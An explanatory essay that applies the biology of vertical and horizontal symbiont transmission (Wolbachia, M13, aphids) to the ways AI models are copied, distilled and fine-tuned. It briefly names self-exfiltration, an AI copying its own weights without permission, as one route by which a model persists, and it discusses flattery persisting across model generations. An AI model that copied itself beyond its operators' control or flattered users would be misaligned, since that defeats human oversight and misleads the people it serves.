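# Vertical and horizontal transmission of AI systems

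## Symbiosis, transmission and the copying of AI models

A symbiont is an organism that lives in close association with another, its host. Biologists call a symbiont's transmission vertical when it passes from a host to that host's offspring, and horizontal when it passes to a host that is not descended from the old one. The difference matters to them because it affects whether the symbiont does well when its host does well. If a bacterium can reach new hosts only through its current host's offspring, its lineage ends when that host dies without any. A cold virus can spread through coughing to people nearby, whether or not the person carrying it ever has children.

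People also copy AI systems, and in more ways than bacteria can copy themselves. Developers train new models on the output of old ones, companies run thousands of copies of a single model, strangers download a published model and alter it, and a character that appeared in one chatbot turns up in another. The biologists' reasoning may apply here too. If an AI can persist only when its human hosts do well, that might favour AIs that help them. It would then matter a good deal which ways of copying an AI make its persistence depend on how well its hosts do.

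A kind of AI can persist, in this sense, without any wish to survive, as long as people copy it more than other kinds. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of human and AI populations that evolve together, defines alignment by how AI systems behave and how that behaviour affects reproduction, not by their internal objectives. The paper lists as a limitation that real selection on AI may happen through the organisations that develop and deploy it. Most copies of an AI exist because somebody at a company decided to make them, which is very different from how a bacterium multiplies by dividing.

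### Hosts, symbionts and harm

"Symbiosis" is neutral as a technical term, though in ordinary speech it suggests a relationship that benefits both sides. Anton de Bary defined it in 1879 as "the living together of unlike organisms". *Ecology and evolution of facilitation among symbionts* uses an equally broad definition, counting as a symbiont anything that lives in or on a host, whether it helps the host, harms it or makes no difference. The host is the party whose resources the symbiont uses.

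Most symbionts both help and harm their hosts, so biologists classify them by their net effect. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* (Shapiro, Williams and Turner, 2016) defines a mutualist as a symbiont that does its host more good than harm, and a parasite as one that does more harm. Virulence is the harm a symbiont does to its host's survival or reproduction, so a parasite that leaves its host in fair health but halves the host's number of offspring is quite virulent.

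Whether a symbiont helps or harms its host can depend on the environment. Shapiro and colleagues grew the gut bacterium *E. coli* in the small wells of a laboratory plate, some of it infected with M13, a thread-shaped virus. To their surprise, the infected bacteria multiplied faster and reached higher densities than the uninfected ones, which made the virus a mutualist, at least in those wells. "Mutualist" and "parasite" therefore describe a relationship under given conditions, and the same organism can be either.

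### Vertical, horizontal and mixed transmission

Pea aphids carry *Buchnera*, bacteria that make nutrients missing from the aphids' diet of plant sap. The mother passes them to her young before birth, so each line of bacteria follows a line of aphids down the generations. This is a very pure form of vertical transmission. *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* (Shapiro and Turner, 2014) uses the pair as its example of a mutualism that the partners cannot do without.

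The bobtail squid *Euprymna scolopes* hatches without its partner, the light-producing bacterium *Vibrio fischeri*, and takes it up from the surrounding seawater. This transmission is horizontal, because the bacteria that settle in a young squid need not have come from its parents. Biologists often expect vertical transmission to favour helpful symbionts, and Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019), in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, cite data that point that way. But horizontally transmitted symbionts can also be helpful, as *V. fischeri* is to the squid.

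Many symbionts spread both vertically and horizontally, including M13, a virus that infects *E. coli*. An infected cell produces thousands of new viruses without dying, and these can infect other cells. When the cell divides, its daughters normally inherit the infection. Occasionally a daughter loses the virus by chance and can then be reinfected from outside. Shapiro and colleagues varied the mixture of the two modes over 20 rounds of growth. They started each round with no uninfected bacteria added, with about 1% or about 50% added, or by moving the virus into an entirely fresh population. The more uninfected cells there were, the more chances the virus had to spread horizontally. Transmission mode is therefore a matter of degree, with *Buchnera* near the vertical end of the scale.

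*The evolution of transmission mode* (Antonovics, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the mode of transmission, such as vertical or airborne, from the route, the physical path from one body to the next. Its vertical routes include the placenta, birth and breast feeding, and its horizontal routes include touch, contaminated food and insect bites. The route does not always determine the mode, because the mode also depends on the relationship between the two hosts. A microbe passes vertically to a baby through its own mother's milk but horizontally through the milk of an unrelated wet nurse, although the route is the same.

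A list of transmission routes also doesn't show which of them sustains a symbiont. The parasite *Toxoplasma* completes its life cycle in cats, which shed it in their faeces, and other animals pick it up from contaminated plants or raw meat. Some of these animals, including rats, can also pass it to their young. Antonovics and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put wild rats in a large outdoor enclosure free of the stages that cats shed. The rat population grew over three years and the share of rats with signs of infection stayed about the same, so the parasite persisted without transmission from cats. Measuring how much each route contributes is hard even for well-studied diseases, and there is no reason to expect it to be easier for AI.

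### The same words in the study of culture

A second field, the study of cultural evolution, uses the same vocabulary in a different sense. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, geneticists at Stanford, published the first mathematical models of how culture changes in 1973 and collected the theory in a 1981 book, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*. They counted as culture all traits "learned by any process of nongenetic transmission" (quoted in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*), which includes skills, accents and food taboos.

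Children get their genes from their parents but can pick up habits from almost anyone. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) describes early models in which a child learned either from its parents or from a randomly chosen member of the group. Researchers used these models to study how the balance between the two affects the variety of traits in a population. *When to retire* (Goto and Plotkin, 2026) gives the current definitions: vertical transmission is from parents to their own offspring, horizontal transmission is between members of the same generation, and oblique transmission is from members of the parents' generation to unrelated members of the next.

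Vertical, horizontal and oblique all describe the learner's relationship to the teacher, and the scheme involves no host. Suppose a schoolteacher gives a pupil a cold and also teaches the pupil a song. The cold has passed horizontally because the pupil is not the teacher's child; their ages don't matter. The song has passed obliquely, though some researchers would call it vertical. *Context congruence*, a study of social learning, notes that many papers count oblique transmission as vertical, and does so itself to contrast learning from experts with learning from peers. In that usage, "vertical" means little more than "from the experienced to the inexperienced".

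Writing on AI often mixes the two uses. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, train populations of small neural networks to agree on symbols for things in pictures. They describe certain earlier models as concerned with "vertical transmission between successive one-agent generations". This is the cultural sense, since each generation is the next network in a series and no network is a host to another.

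Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, uses terms from both symbiosis research and the study of cultural transmission. Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, argues that humans and their AI devices could begin to evolve as a single unit if children's devices got their contents from their parents' devices. The article compares inherited microbes with the vertically transmitted bacteria of insects, then calls the handing down of a phone's contents "cultural transmission", and elsewhere describes political and religious ideas as spreading horizontally. Mixing the terms causes no confusion in Rainey's main case, because the child is both the learner and the host's offspring. *Cognition spaces* (2026) applies the word "host" to culture, describing memes, the units of culture that people pass on by imitation, as shaping their hosts' behaviour. *Persona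 Parasitology*, an essay on chatbot characters that spread among users, borrows a third set of terms from the study of parasites: direct, environmental and vector transmission.

Mixing the cultural and biological senses causes trouble in a very common case, where a developer trains a new model on an old model's answers. In the cultural sense this looks vertical, since the older model teaches the younger. In the biological sense nobody can classify it until they decide who the host is (a user, a family, a firm, humanity and another model are all candidates) and then establish whether the new host descends from the old one. The biological sense is relevant to the question about persistence, because a host's success matters only in that sense.

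### What a model is and how people copy it

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The strengths of the connections between units are called the model's weights (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). They are stored in computer files as a very long list of numbers. Together with the comparatively short program that runs the network, the weights determine how the model responds to any input.

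A language model's weights are set by a training program rather than by hand. They start out more or less random. The program shows the model a stretch of text and has it assign probabilities to what comes next. It compares the prediction with the real continuation, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. By the report's estimate, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

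After this first stage, pre-training, a model can continue a text in almost any voice. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes such a model as something like an author able to simulate a vast range of characters, one of which is the helpful assistant that users meet. Developers bring out the assistant by training the model further on example conversations and scored answers. A recognisable character like this is called a persona. A persona is distinct from the weights, because one set of weights can produce several personas and models with unrelated weights can produce much the same persona.

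Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a new purpose. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, for example. The training starts from the old weights and alters them, so the new model is a modified copy of the old one. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch.

Distillation does not require transferring a model's weights. The developer asks one model, the teacher, many questions, records its answers, and trains a second model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student can be much smaller and have a different internal design. If the developer owns the teacher, the student can also train on the exact probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word, which contain more information than the finished text. An outsider may have access only to the text, but anyone who can use the teacher can collect it.

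Serving a model to the public means loading the same weights onto many machines. Unlike the offspring of dividing bacteria, these copies are exact, and conversations usually do not alter them. The information a chatbot keeps about a user is stored in separate files, which the system adds to the model's input when that user returns. Variation therefore arises mainly when somebody trains, fine-tunes or distils a model, or when the same weights run with different instructions and histories for different users.

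Most of the leading companies keep their weights private and sell access. The alternative is open-weight release, which the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* defines as making the trained weights available to download and run locally. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing such models, stresses that developers cannot recall released weights and that others can fine-tune the models to get around the built-in safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that versions of an open model are hard to trace once they have spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best available ones by about three months on average.

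Replacement is the closest an AI model comes to death, but much of the model can survive it. The developer stops serving the old model and moves its users to a newer one, often within a year or two. The old weights may stay in storage, and if they were ever public, others can keep running them. Even if every copy disappeared, the old model's dispositions (stable tendencies, such as flattering users) might continue in a successor trained on its answers. The term "AI lineage" is therefore useful for describing a series of models or copies connected by descent, whether through copied weights, training data or the training recipe.

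### The routes

An AI, or some of its dispositions, can pass onward in at least these ways:

- A parent hands an assistant and its stored history to a child, or a firm hands its system to another firm.
- A developer trains its next model with the data, recipe or outputs of the last one, or distils a large model into a smaller one.
- An operator copies the weights onto more machines.
- A developer publishes the weights, and other people download and run them.
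- Other people fine-tune those weights for purposes of their own.
- An outside developer collects a model's answers and distils them into a different model.
- Users post a persona's messages, or the prompts that bring it out, and other users paste them into their own chatbots.
- Text by or about an AI ends up in the training data of later models.
- An AI system copies its own weights, without permission, to hardware outside its operator's control, which researchers call self-exfiltration.

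## Why inherited symbionts tend to help their hosts, and when they do not

Biologists have a reason to expect inherited symbionts to help their hosts. Strains of a symbiont differ in how they affect the host, and their descendants inherit these differences. For example, one strain of gut bacteria might make slightly more of a vitamin than another, or use slightly less of the host's sugar. If the symbiont can reach new hosts only through its current host's offspring, a strain that helps its host reproduce more will be in more hosts in the next generation. Over many generations, it displaces the strains that help their hosts less.

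The conclusion follows if all of those statements are true, but in nature at least one is often false. Many inherited symbionts also spread by contagion. Some inherited bacteria become more common by reducing the reproduction of hosts that lack them, which the argument leaves out. Many helpful symbionts are not inherited at all, so inheritance can't be the only reason symbionts help their hosts.

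### Counting a strain's new infections

Suppose an infected host leaves w offspring, a share v of them inherit the infection, and the symbiont also spreads from that host to h unrelated hosts. The number of new infections is then

W = v·w + h

Engelstädter and Hurst (2009) point out in *What Use Are Male Hosts?* that the early models of Fine (1975) and Lipsitch and colleagues (1995) add the vertical and horizontal parts in this way. Their own model of insect bacteria multiplies the two parts, because insects inherit the bacteria first and spread them later, when they mate. Adding them is simpler and is enough to show the logic.

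Suppose a bacterium has a mild strain and a harsh strain, and 95% of an infected host's offspring inherit whichever strain it carries. That rate is realistic for the bacterium *Wolbachia* in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. *From Parasite to Mutualist* (Weeks, Turelli and colleagues, 2007) puts the share of eggs that inherit it in the wild at about 95.5%. In *Rapid Sequential Spread of Two Wolbachia Variants in Drosophila simulans*, 342 of 350 offspring of infected wild mothers carried it. The example's other numbers are invented.

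| Strain | w | h | W with contagion | W without contagion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| Harsh | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.34 | 1.14 |

A host with the harsh strain has 0.8 fewer offspring than one with the mild strain, and so passes on 0.76 fewer infections by inheritance. But the harsh strain also spreads to 1.1 more unrelated hosts, so it produces more infections overall. Without contagion, and with the strains otherwise unchanged, the mild strain produces two-thirds more infections than the harsh one.

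Harm and contagiousness often rise together because a microbe that multiplies faster inside its host releases more copies to infect others and also uses up more of the host. Biologists call this the trade-off between virulence and transmission. Shillcock, Úbeda and Wild (2023), in *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations*, write it as β = m·αⁿ, where α is the rate at which the infection kills hosts, β measures how readily it spreads to new ones, m is a constant, and n lies between 0 and 1. If n is one half, a strain has to kill its hosts four times as fast to spread twice as readily. Because returns diminish in this way and a dead host infects nobody, even a parasite that never passes from parent to offspring can do best at an intermediate level of harm.

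The values of h in the table also assume that nearly every host the symbiont meets is uninfected, but such hosts become scarcer as an infection spreads. Suppose half the population already carries one strain or the other, and no host can catch a second. Both values of h then halve, so the harsh strain scores 1.74 and the mild one 1.95. In this example, the mild strain overtakes the harsh one once fewer than about 69% of hosts are uninfected. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of the theory and its tests, describes a feedback of this kind. It reports that models of mixed transmission predict lower virulence whichever route is more common.

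### How much an inherited symbiont has to help

A symbiont that relies on inheritance alone competes both with rival strains and with having no symbiont at all. Suppose infected hosts leave w offspring each, a fraction v of which inherit the symbiont, and uninfected hosts leave u. The infected share of the population grows only when v·w is greater than u, or equivalently when w/u is greater than 1/v. If v is 0.95, infected hosts must leave about 5% more offspring than uninfected ones to make up for the young that don't inherit the infection, so a symbiont that neither helps nor harms its host slowly disappears. Engelstädter and Hurst trace this condition to Fine's 1975 paper.

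*Positive selection on mitochondria may eliminate heritable microbes from arthropod populations* derives the same threshold and also gives the share of hosts infected at equilibrium. If the symbiont raises its host's reproduction by a fraction B and a fraction μ of an infected host's offspring fail to inherit it, that share is 1 − μ(1 + B)/B. With a 5% failure rate, a benefit of 10% leaves 45% of hosts infected. A benefit of 6% leaves only about 12% infected, so a modestly helpful symbiont can be rare even when 95% of an infected host's offspring inherit it.

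Parasites are in a worse position because, by definition, they lower w. According to the virulence review, strict vertical transmission should be exceedingly rare for this reason, and almost all inherited parasites can also spread horizontally. *The evolution of virulence in pathogens with vertical and horizontal transmission* uses a mathematical model to show that a harmful inherited strain can still persist if it protects its host against a more harmful contagious strain, because its hosts then do better than those infected with the contagious one.

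A similar explanation may be needed for a parasite of the water flea *Daphnia magna*. In *Virulence and transmission modes of two microsporidia in Daphnia magna*, Mangin and Lipsitch compared two single-celled parasites, one that spreads only horizontally and one, *Tuzetia*, that mothers pass to their young very efficiently. They could not get *Tuzetia* to spread horizontally in the laboratory, yet it reduced the fleas' survival and lifetime reproduction much more than the other parasite did. A purely inherited parasite that harmful should die out. Either *Tuzetia* spreads between fleas in ponds in a way the laboratory did not reproduce, or it helps fleas there in a way that laboratory fleas did not need.

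### Experiments that changed the route

Researchers can test the argument directly by making some populations of a symbiont spread vertically and others horizontally, then measuring the effects on hosts. Bull, Molineux and Rice published an early experiment of this kind in 1991, using a thread-shaped virus that infects *E. coli*. Leeks and colleagues count it among the studies in which vertical transmission favoured more cooperative symbionts. The virus carried a gene for antibiotic resistance, so it could benefit the bacteria from the start. As Shapiro and colleagues recount, this line of work showed that such viruses could evolve to benefit their hosts more. Oddly, the virus also stopped producing infectious particles under vertical transmission, and its remnants persisted as loops of DNA inside the cell or as part of the bacterial chromosome.

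Shapiro and colleagues' 2016 experiment with the virus M13 began without an added resistance gene. They kept 18 populations under each of four regimes. The viruses that had to infect entirely fresh bacteria each time did not become the most harmful, although they should have if contagion breeds harm. Bacteria newly infected with them grew about as well as bacteria infected with the original virus.

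When the researchers added no uninfected bacteria, 15 of the 18 populations had no recoverable virus by the end. This is surprising for a virus that helped its host, but imperfect inheritance can explain it. Cell division occasionally produces a daughter cell without the virus, and these losses add up when there are few chances of reinfection. When the researchers simulated the experiment without mutation or evolution, a helpful virus could disappear even if more than 90% of daughter cells inherited it.

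Bacteria grew fastest in the intermediate regime, where uninfected cells made up about 1% of the bacteria at the start of each round. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that a little horizontal transmission may help a mutualism evolve, but the evidence is weak. Bacteria from this regime were the only ones that grew significantly faster than the original infected strain, but growth did not differ significantly among the three regimes in which both partners could evolve. The researchers also could not cure the evolved bacteria of the virus, so they could not measure how much of the improvement was due to the virus.

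They did find that viruses from those three regimes had become harmful to the original bacteria. The same viruses did not harm the hosts they had evolved with, probably because those bacteria had come to tolerate them. Shapiro and Turner (2018), in *Evolution of mutualism from parasitism in experimental virus populations*, let six of the harmful viruses each evolve with the original bacteria for another 20 rounds. Mutualism returned in almost every population, and in the rest the virus did no harm.

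An experiment with amoebae fits the simple argument much better. In *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020) worked with a bacterium related to chlamydia that lives inside amoebae and naturally spreads both vertically and horizontally. In the vertical regime, they let infected amoebae divide and washed away the bacteria's infectious stage every day. In the horizontal regime, they collected that stage once a week, used it to infect fresh amoebae and discarded the old hosts. The experiment ran for 14 months, or more than 500 bacterial generations.

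Then they put both kinds of bacteria into amoebae that had never been infected. The horizontally spread bacteria roughly halved the amoebae's net growth, while amoebae with the vertically spread bacteria grew at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of uninfected ones. Six hours after infection, the horizontal strain was already twice as numerous as the vertical one, so contagiousness and harm had risen together, as expected from the trade-off.

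The genetic results support the premise that strains already differ, because selection acted mostly on variants present from the start. Of 1,436 genetic variants in the founding population, about 81% became markedly more common under horizontal than under vertical transmission. Only 33 new variants appeared in the two regimes combined. Vertical transmission produced a harmless symbiont, however, not a helpful one. Removing the reward for harm is enough to favour restraint, but a symbiont can become useful only if there are also strains that do something useful.

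### Comparing species

Each experiment covers only one pair of species. To see whether the pattern is general, Fisher, Henry and colleagues collected published experiments in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (2017) that compared how hosts fared with and without their bacteria. The experiments covered 106 partnerships between 58 kinds of bacteria and 89 host species, including insects, plants, fungi, molluscs and worms. The team classed a symbiont as vertical if it passed mainly from parent to offspring, even if it occasionally spread in other ways.

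Hosts' fitness fell by an average of 52% when they lost a vertically transmitted symbiont, compared with 21% when they lost a horizontally transmitted one. The difference remained after Fisher and colleagues accounted for the family trees of both hosts and bacteria. They did this because related species tend to resemble each other, so a few well-studied families could create a false pattern. The difference also remained when they used only experiments that counted offspring.

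The effect of losing a symbiont also depends on what it does for the host. Among inherited symbionts, losing one that supplied nutrients reduced the host's fitness by 61%, about three times the reduction from losing one that defended against enemies. Losing a nutritional symbiont acquired from outside reduced fitness by 19%, about as much as losing an inherited defender. The figures for defenders are less reliable because they depend on how many enemies the experimenters exposed the hosts to.

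There are exceptions in both directions. Each generation of the giant tubeworm *Riftia* takes up its bacteria from the surrounding sea and cannot live without them. Aphids pass the defensive bacterium *Regiella* to their young very reliably, but losing it does them no appreciable harm.

The study supports the argument less strongly than the gap between 52% and 21% might suggest. It includes only bacteria for which somebody had reported a benefit and leaves out those that manipulate their hosts' reproduction, so it can't show how often inherited symbionts are harmful. Insects are over-represented and marine animals under-represented, though Fisher and colleagues think that the difficulty of removing the most essential symbionts biases their result downwards, if anything. The drop in fitness also measures how much the host depends on its symbiont, which isn't quite the same as how much the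 symbiont helps. An insect whose ancestors have carried the same bacteria for millions of years may have lost the ability to live without them. Fisher and colleagues say that such comparisons do not demonstrate causation, and rely on the experiments for that.

### Inherited bacteria that do not need to help

*Wolbachia* lives inside the cells of about half of all insect species, and mothers pass it on in their eggs. In many species it causes cytoplasmic incompatibility, contrary to the simple argument that an inherited symbiont should help its host. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, many of the embryos die. Infected females can mate with any male without this loss.

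Cytoplasmic incompatibility raises infected females' relative success without raising their absolute success. A purely inherited symbiont spreads when v·w is greater than u, and cytoplasmic incompatibility lowers u, the reproductive success of uninfected females. Weeks and colleagues use a field estimate that when infected males fertilise uninfected females' eggs, 55% as many hatch as normal. Suppose infected females lay 10% fewer eggs and all their young inherit the bacterium. The infection then declines until about 22% of males are infected. Above that level, uninfected females lose more than a tenth of their offspring on average, so the infection spreads even though infected females lay fewer eggs.

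Starting in the 1980s, a strain of *Wolbachia* spread in this way through California's fruit flies, covering more than 700 kilometres within a decade. In the laboratory, infected females from that period laid 15 to 20% fewer eggs than uninfected ones. Someone who knew only that the bacterium passed from mother to offspring would have wrongly guessed that it helped the flies.

Later evidence is more favourable to the argument. Weeks and colleagues collected flies from the same region in the early 2000s, cured some of them with an antibiotic and counted eggs again. Infected females now laid about 10% more than uninfected ones. To find out whether the flies or the bacteria had changed, the researchers crossed the old strain of bacteria into new flies and the new strain into old flies. Egg counts depended on the strain of bacteria, not the flies' genes, so the bacterium had gone from harmful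 to helpful in under 20 years.

Once most flies are infected, selection among mutually compatible strains of *Wolbachia* favours whichever leaves more infected daughters, the product v·w, because incompatibility gives none of them an advantage over the others. Egg production in wild-caught infected females rose from 92% of normal in 1988–89 to 103% in 1992–93, which fits this expectation, but the increase just missed statistical significance.

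The benefits *Wolbachia* gives its hosts may not last. In *Why Wolbachia-induced cytoplasmic incompatibility is so common*, Turelli, Katznelson and Ginsberg (2022) argue that cytoplasmic incompatibility keeps the bacterium common in a host species even after those benefits wane or vanish, and that this also makes it more likely to spread to other species. Another bacterium, *Lariskella*, seems to spread without benefiting its host at all. According to *The facultative intracellular symbiont Lariskella is neutral for lifetime fitness*, it spreads by cytoplasmic incompatibility and does not change the lifetime reproduction of its host, a leaf-footed bug.

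Other inherited bacteria kill their hosts' sons. Males usually can't pass the bacteria on, so killing them doesn't reduce transmission, and it can leave more food for their sisters, who can pass the bacteria on. Engelstädter and Hurst give a formula for when such bacteria can spread. If 95% of offspring inherit the bacterium and it kills every infected son, it can spread once the surviving siblings recover about 6% of the resources their dead brothers would have used. The mother loses nearly half her young, but more of her daughters survive, and for the bacteria, w in the count includes only daughters.

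Some bacteria and other parasites, called feminisers, turn male hosts into females. Hatcher, Dunn and Tofts (2000) note in *Co-existence of hosts and sex ratio distorters in structured populations* that efficient feminisers should drive a well-mixed host population extinct for lack of males. An inherited symbiont can therefore destroy its host population even though its own survival depends on its host's line of daughters.

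Horizontal transmission can protect male hosts. Some aphid bacteria pass from male to female during mating as well as from mother to young. They benefit from a male's survival only because he can infect his mates, and a strain that killed males would lose that route. Engelstädter and Hurst suggest that this may be why such bacteria have remained helpful to hosts of both sexes.

### Helpful symbionts from outside

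Like squid, reef-building corals and people acquire useful microbes from their surroundings, and most plants get their root fungi from the soil. In the count, such symbionts depend on h, and harsh strains do not necessarily have the higher h. If we swap the two values in the earlier example, so that the mild strain infects 1.2 unrelated hosts and the harsh one 0.1, the mild strain scores 3.10 and the harsh one 1.24, a wider gap than inheritance alone produced.

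Shapiro and Turner (2014) describe ways this can happen. One is partner choice, in which hosts admit or keep the more helpful symbionts. Strains of the squid's bacteria that give off less light are worse at colonising it, possibly because the squid rejects them. Leaf-cutter ants may prefer to cultivate fungus that carries the more beneficial strains of bacteria. Biologists use the term "sanctions" for cases where the host penalises unhelpful partners. A plant would be applying a sanction if it sent less sugar to a root fungus after receiving little phosphorus from it.

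Hosts don't always need to choose between symbionts to end up with helpful ones. The same gene may make a symbiont both more infectious and more useful. The squid's bacteria might be an example, since swimming and glowing are both associated with successful colonisation, though it is hard to tell whether the squid is instead rejecting bacteria that lack these abilities. A symbiont may also help its host by feeding on its waste. The marine worm *Olavius algarvensis* has no excretory system, and bacteria that consume more of its waste can multiply faster while leaving the worm better off.

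Shapiro and Turner modelled these mechanisms in a population of infected and uninfected hosts, varying how often uninfected hosts arrived from elsewhere and how reliably infected hosts passed the symbiont to their young. In the version with partner choice, a symbiont's chance of getting into a host rises with the ratio of its benefits to its costs. When the link between helping and spreading was strong enough, a greater supply of uninfected hosts favoured more helpful symbionts. More reliable inheritance could favour less helpful ones, because young that inherit a symbiont are no longer available for others to colonise, and so helpful strains have fewer chances to be chosen. This might explain why many partnerships that rely on choice have no vertical transmission.

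The model assumes that hosts can tell good symbionts from bad. Real hosts respond to something they can detect, such as light or a supply of phosphorus, and a strain that produced the signal without the benefit would get in just as easily. Partner choice therefore protects a host only to the extent that it can tell such strains from helpful ones. Shapiro and Turner acknowledge that all mutualisms are in principle open to this kind of cheating.

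Repeated contact can also favour helpful symbionts, even if the host does not select among them. If a symbiont stays with one host for a long time and multiplies there, keeping the host alive gives it more time to spread. If it doesn't travel far, its descendants may settle on the old host's offspring or neighbours. This is close to inheritance, even though every host picks up its symbionts from outside. Fisher and colleagues cite experiments in which limited movement favoured more cooperation between species.

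### When inheritance is good evidence of help

How many strains share a host turns out to matter a great deal. Helping usually costs a symbiont something, and if several strains live in the same host, one that contributes nothing can enjoy what the others provide. Vertical transmission reduces this problem, because a host that gets all its symbionts from one parent tends to carry close relatives. Leeks and colleagues built a model to find out whether this effect or the shared fate of symbiont and host was the more important. They let a symbiont devote a share x of its resources to the host, and derived the level at which evolution would settle:

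x = A / (A + λ(k − 1)), where A = f(1 − λ) + s

Here λ is the share of transmission that is horizontal, and k is the number of symbionts that found each new infection. The numbers f and s describe how steeply the host's fertility and survival rise with the help it gets. When both are 1, purely vertical transmission gives an x of 1, the highest level the model allows. Purely horizontal transmission gives 0.1 with ten founders per host, but 1 with a single founder. The symbionts in a single-founder host all descend from one cell, so they have no competitors that could benefit from their help while helping less, and the model assumes that a host must survive for its symbionts to infect others. Under most conditions that Leeks and colleagues examined, relatedness among the symbionts in a host affected cooperation more than the mode of transmission did.

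Symbionts inherited from a single mother may still compete inside the host in ways that harm it, because mutations arise among them. Chrostek and Teixeira (2015), in *Mutualism Breakdown by Amplification of Wolbachia Genes*, studied an inherited bacterial strain that multiplies massively in fruit flies and shortens their lives. They traced the harm to extra copies of a stretch of eight genes. Flies whose bacteria had more copies carried more bacteria and died sooner. A variant of this kind can increase its share of the bacteria within a fly, at least for a while, before the fly's poorer health makes the variant less likely to be passed on.

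How much harm an inherited symbiont can do and still spread also depends on whether one parent or both pass it on. *Maternal transmission as a microbial symbiont sieve* compares the two cases with simple algebra. If only mothers transmit the symbiont, and do so perfectly, it spreads from rarity only when it benefits its carriers. If fathers transmit it too, a rare carrier of either sex will nearly always mate with a non-carrier, and all their young become carriers. The symbiont's share of the population would then double each generation if it did no harm, so it can spread even while cutting its carriers' reproduction by almost half. This is strictly still vertical transmission, but it resembles contagion in that the symbiont enters the family line of the uninfected mate.

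Most of the theory treats the host as fixed, but hosts evolve too. Shillcock and colleagues modelled the pathogen's deadliness and the host's speed of recovery evolving in response to each other, with faster recovery reducing the host's reproduction. Under complete vertical transmission, every infected host's offspring are born infected, so clearing the infection also protects later offspring, which makes fast recovery more worthwhile. The pathogen then has less time in each host, which favours strains that spread fast and do more damage. Wherever the model had a stable outcome under complete vertical transmission, hosts recovered faster and infections killed faster than with no vertical transmission. From other starting points, deadliness and recovery speed both fell steadily. Mild outcomes were more likely when extra harm to the host increased contagion only slightly, when the host population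 was growing quickly, and usually when faster recovery greatly reduced reproduction.

Inheritance is good evidence that a symbiont helps its host when nearly all new infections pass from parent to offspring, and when strains differ in their effect on the host and pass those differences on. Each host must also carry a single strain or close relatives, and the symbiont must not be able to gain by killing sons or by lowering the reproduction of uninfected hosts. Where many new infections come from unrelated hosts, the outcome also depends on which strains spread better between them. Horizontal spread favours helpful strains, as inheritance does, if hosts reject harmful ones, but it favours harmful strains if using up the host makes a strain more contagious, at least while uninfected hosts are plentiful.

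## Which part of an AI system is the symbiont, and who is its host

When *Wolbachia* infects fruit flies, the fly is clearly the host, the bacterium is the symbiont, and the host's offspring are easy to identify. With AI, we have to choose what to treat as the host, the symbiont and the host's offspring, and each choice can change whether a route such as distillation counts as vertical or horizontal.

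### Candidate symbionts

Suppose a company retires a chatbot known for flattering its users. The company deletes the weights but trains a new model on the chatbot's old answers. The new model has a different name and a drier tone, but it flatters people too.

Whether the symbiont survived depends on which part of the AI system it was. The weight file is extinct, and the persona probably is too, because its recognisable character has gone. But the disposition to flatter has survived and may now reach more people than before. The AI lineage has also continued, since the old answers connect one model to the next.

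Philosophers have drawn up similar lists to identify what in an AI system could have a mind, if anything could. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider the model as a whole and the "virtual instance", which is roughly the model as it runs in one conversation. They add two candidates based on personas: the stretch of a single conversation in which a persona is active, and all such stretches taken together, across every conversation with the same model. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI's character, describes a list of six: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and the model together with the system around it.

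A symbiont needs descendants, though not a mind, and this rules out some of these candidates. A single conversation normally leaves no descendants. Nothing in it can spread unless someone saves it, posts it or uses it as training data, and what spreads then is a text or a disposition.

For the argument about helpful symbionts, the disposition is usually the best choice of symbiont, because the argument concerns variants that differ in their effects on a host, and a weight file affects people only through how the model behaves. A persona is a looser bundle of dispositions with a name and a style. Arguably it is a symptom, and the underlying pattern of text is what spreads. *This Is So Claude!* also describes a view that goes further, treating AI systems as artefacts that count as the same or different depending on how far they can be trusted in each context, regardless of their physical make-up.

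Dispositions are passed on together. A company that builds its next model from its best programming model may also pass on that model's flattery, even if no user ever benefited from it. The equivalent in organisms is called linkage. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a harmful gene can spread alongside a useful one. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) applies this idea to AI, treating training data, design features and fine-tuning objectives as the genetic information that models share. So it often makes sense to ask whether a disposition helps people, but to count the models or lineages that carry it.

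### Candidate hosts

An AI system uses the resources of several parties at once, and any of them could count as its host.

| Host | What the AI uses | The host's offspring |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Attention, money, personal data | The user's children |
| A family | The same, from a whole household | Households the children set up |
| A firm | Computers, staff, capital | Spin-offs and perhaps subsidiaries |
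| Humanity | Electricity, chips, labour | None |
| Another model | Its weights and computing time | Models trained from it |

The entries in the last column become less natural further down. A user's children are offspring in the ordinary sense, but it is harder to say what counts as a firm's offspring. If three engineers leave to found a competitor, the new firm could be seen as the old firm's offspring or as an unrelated host. Firms also succeed mostly by growing and surviving, whereas a fly's evolutionary success depends on how many young it leaves.

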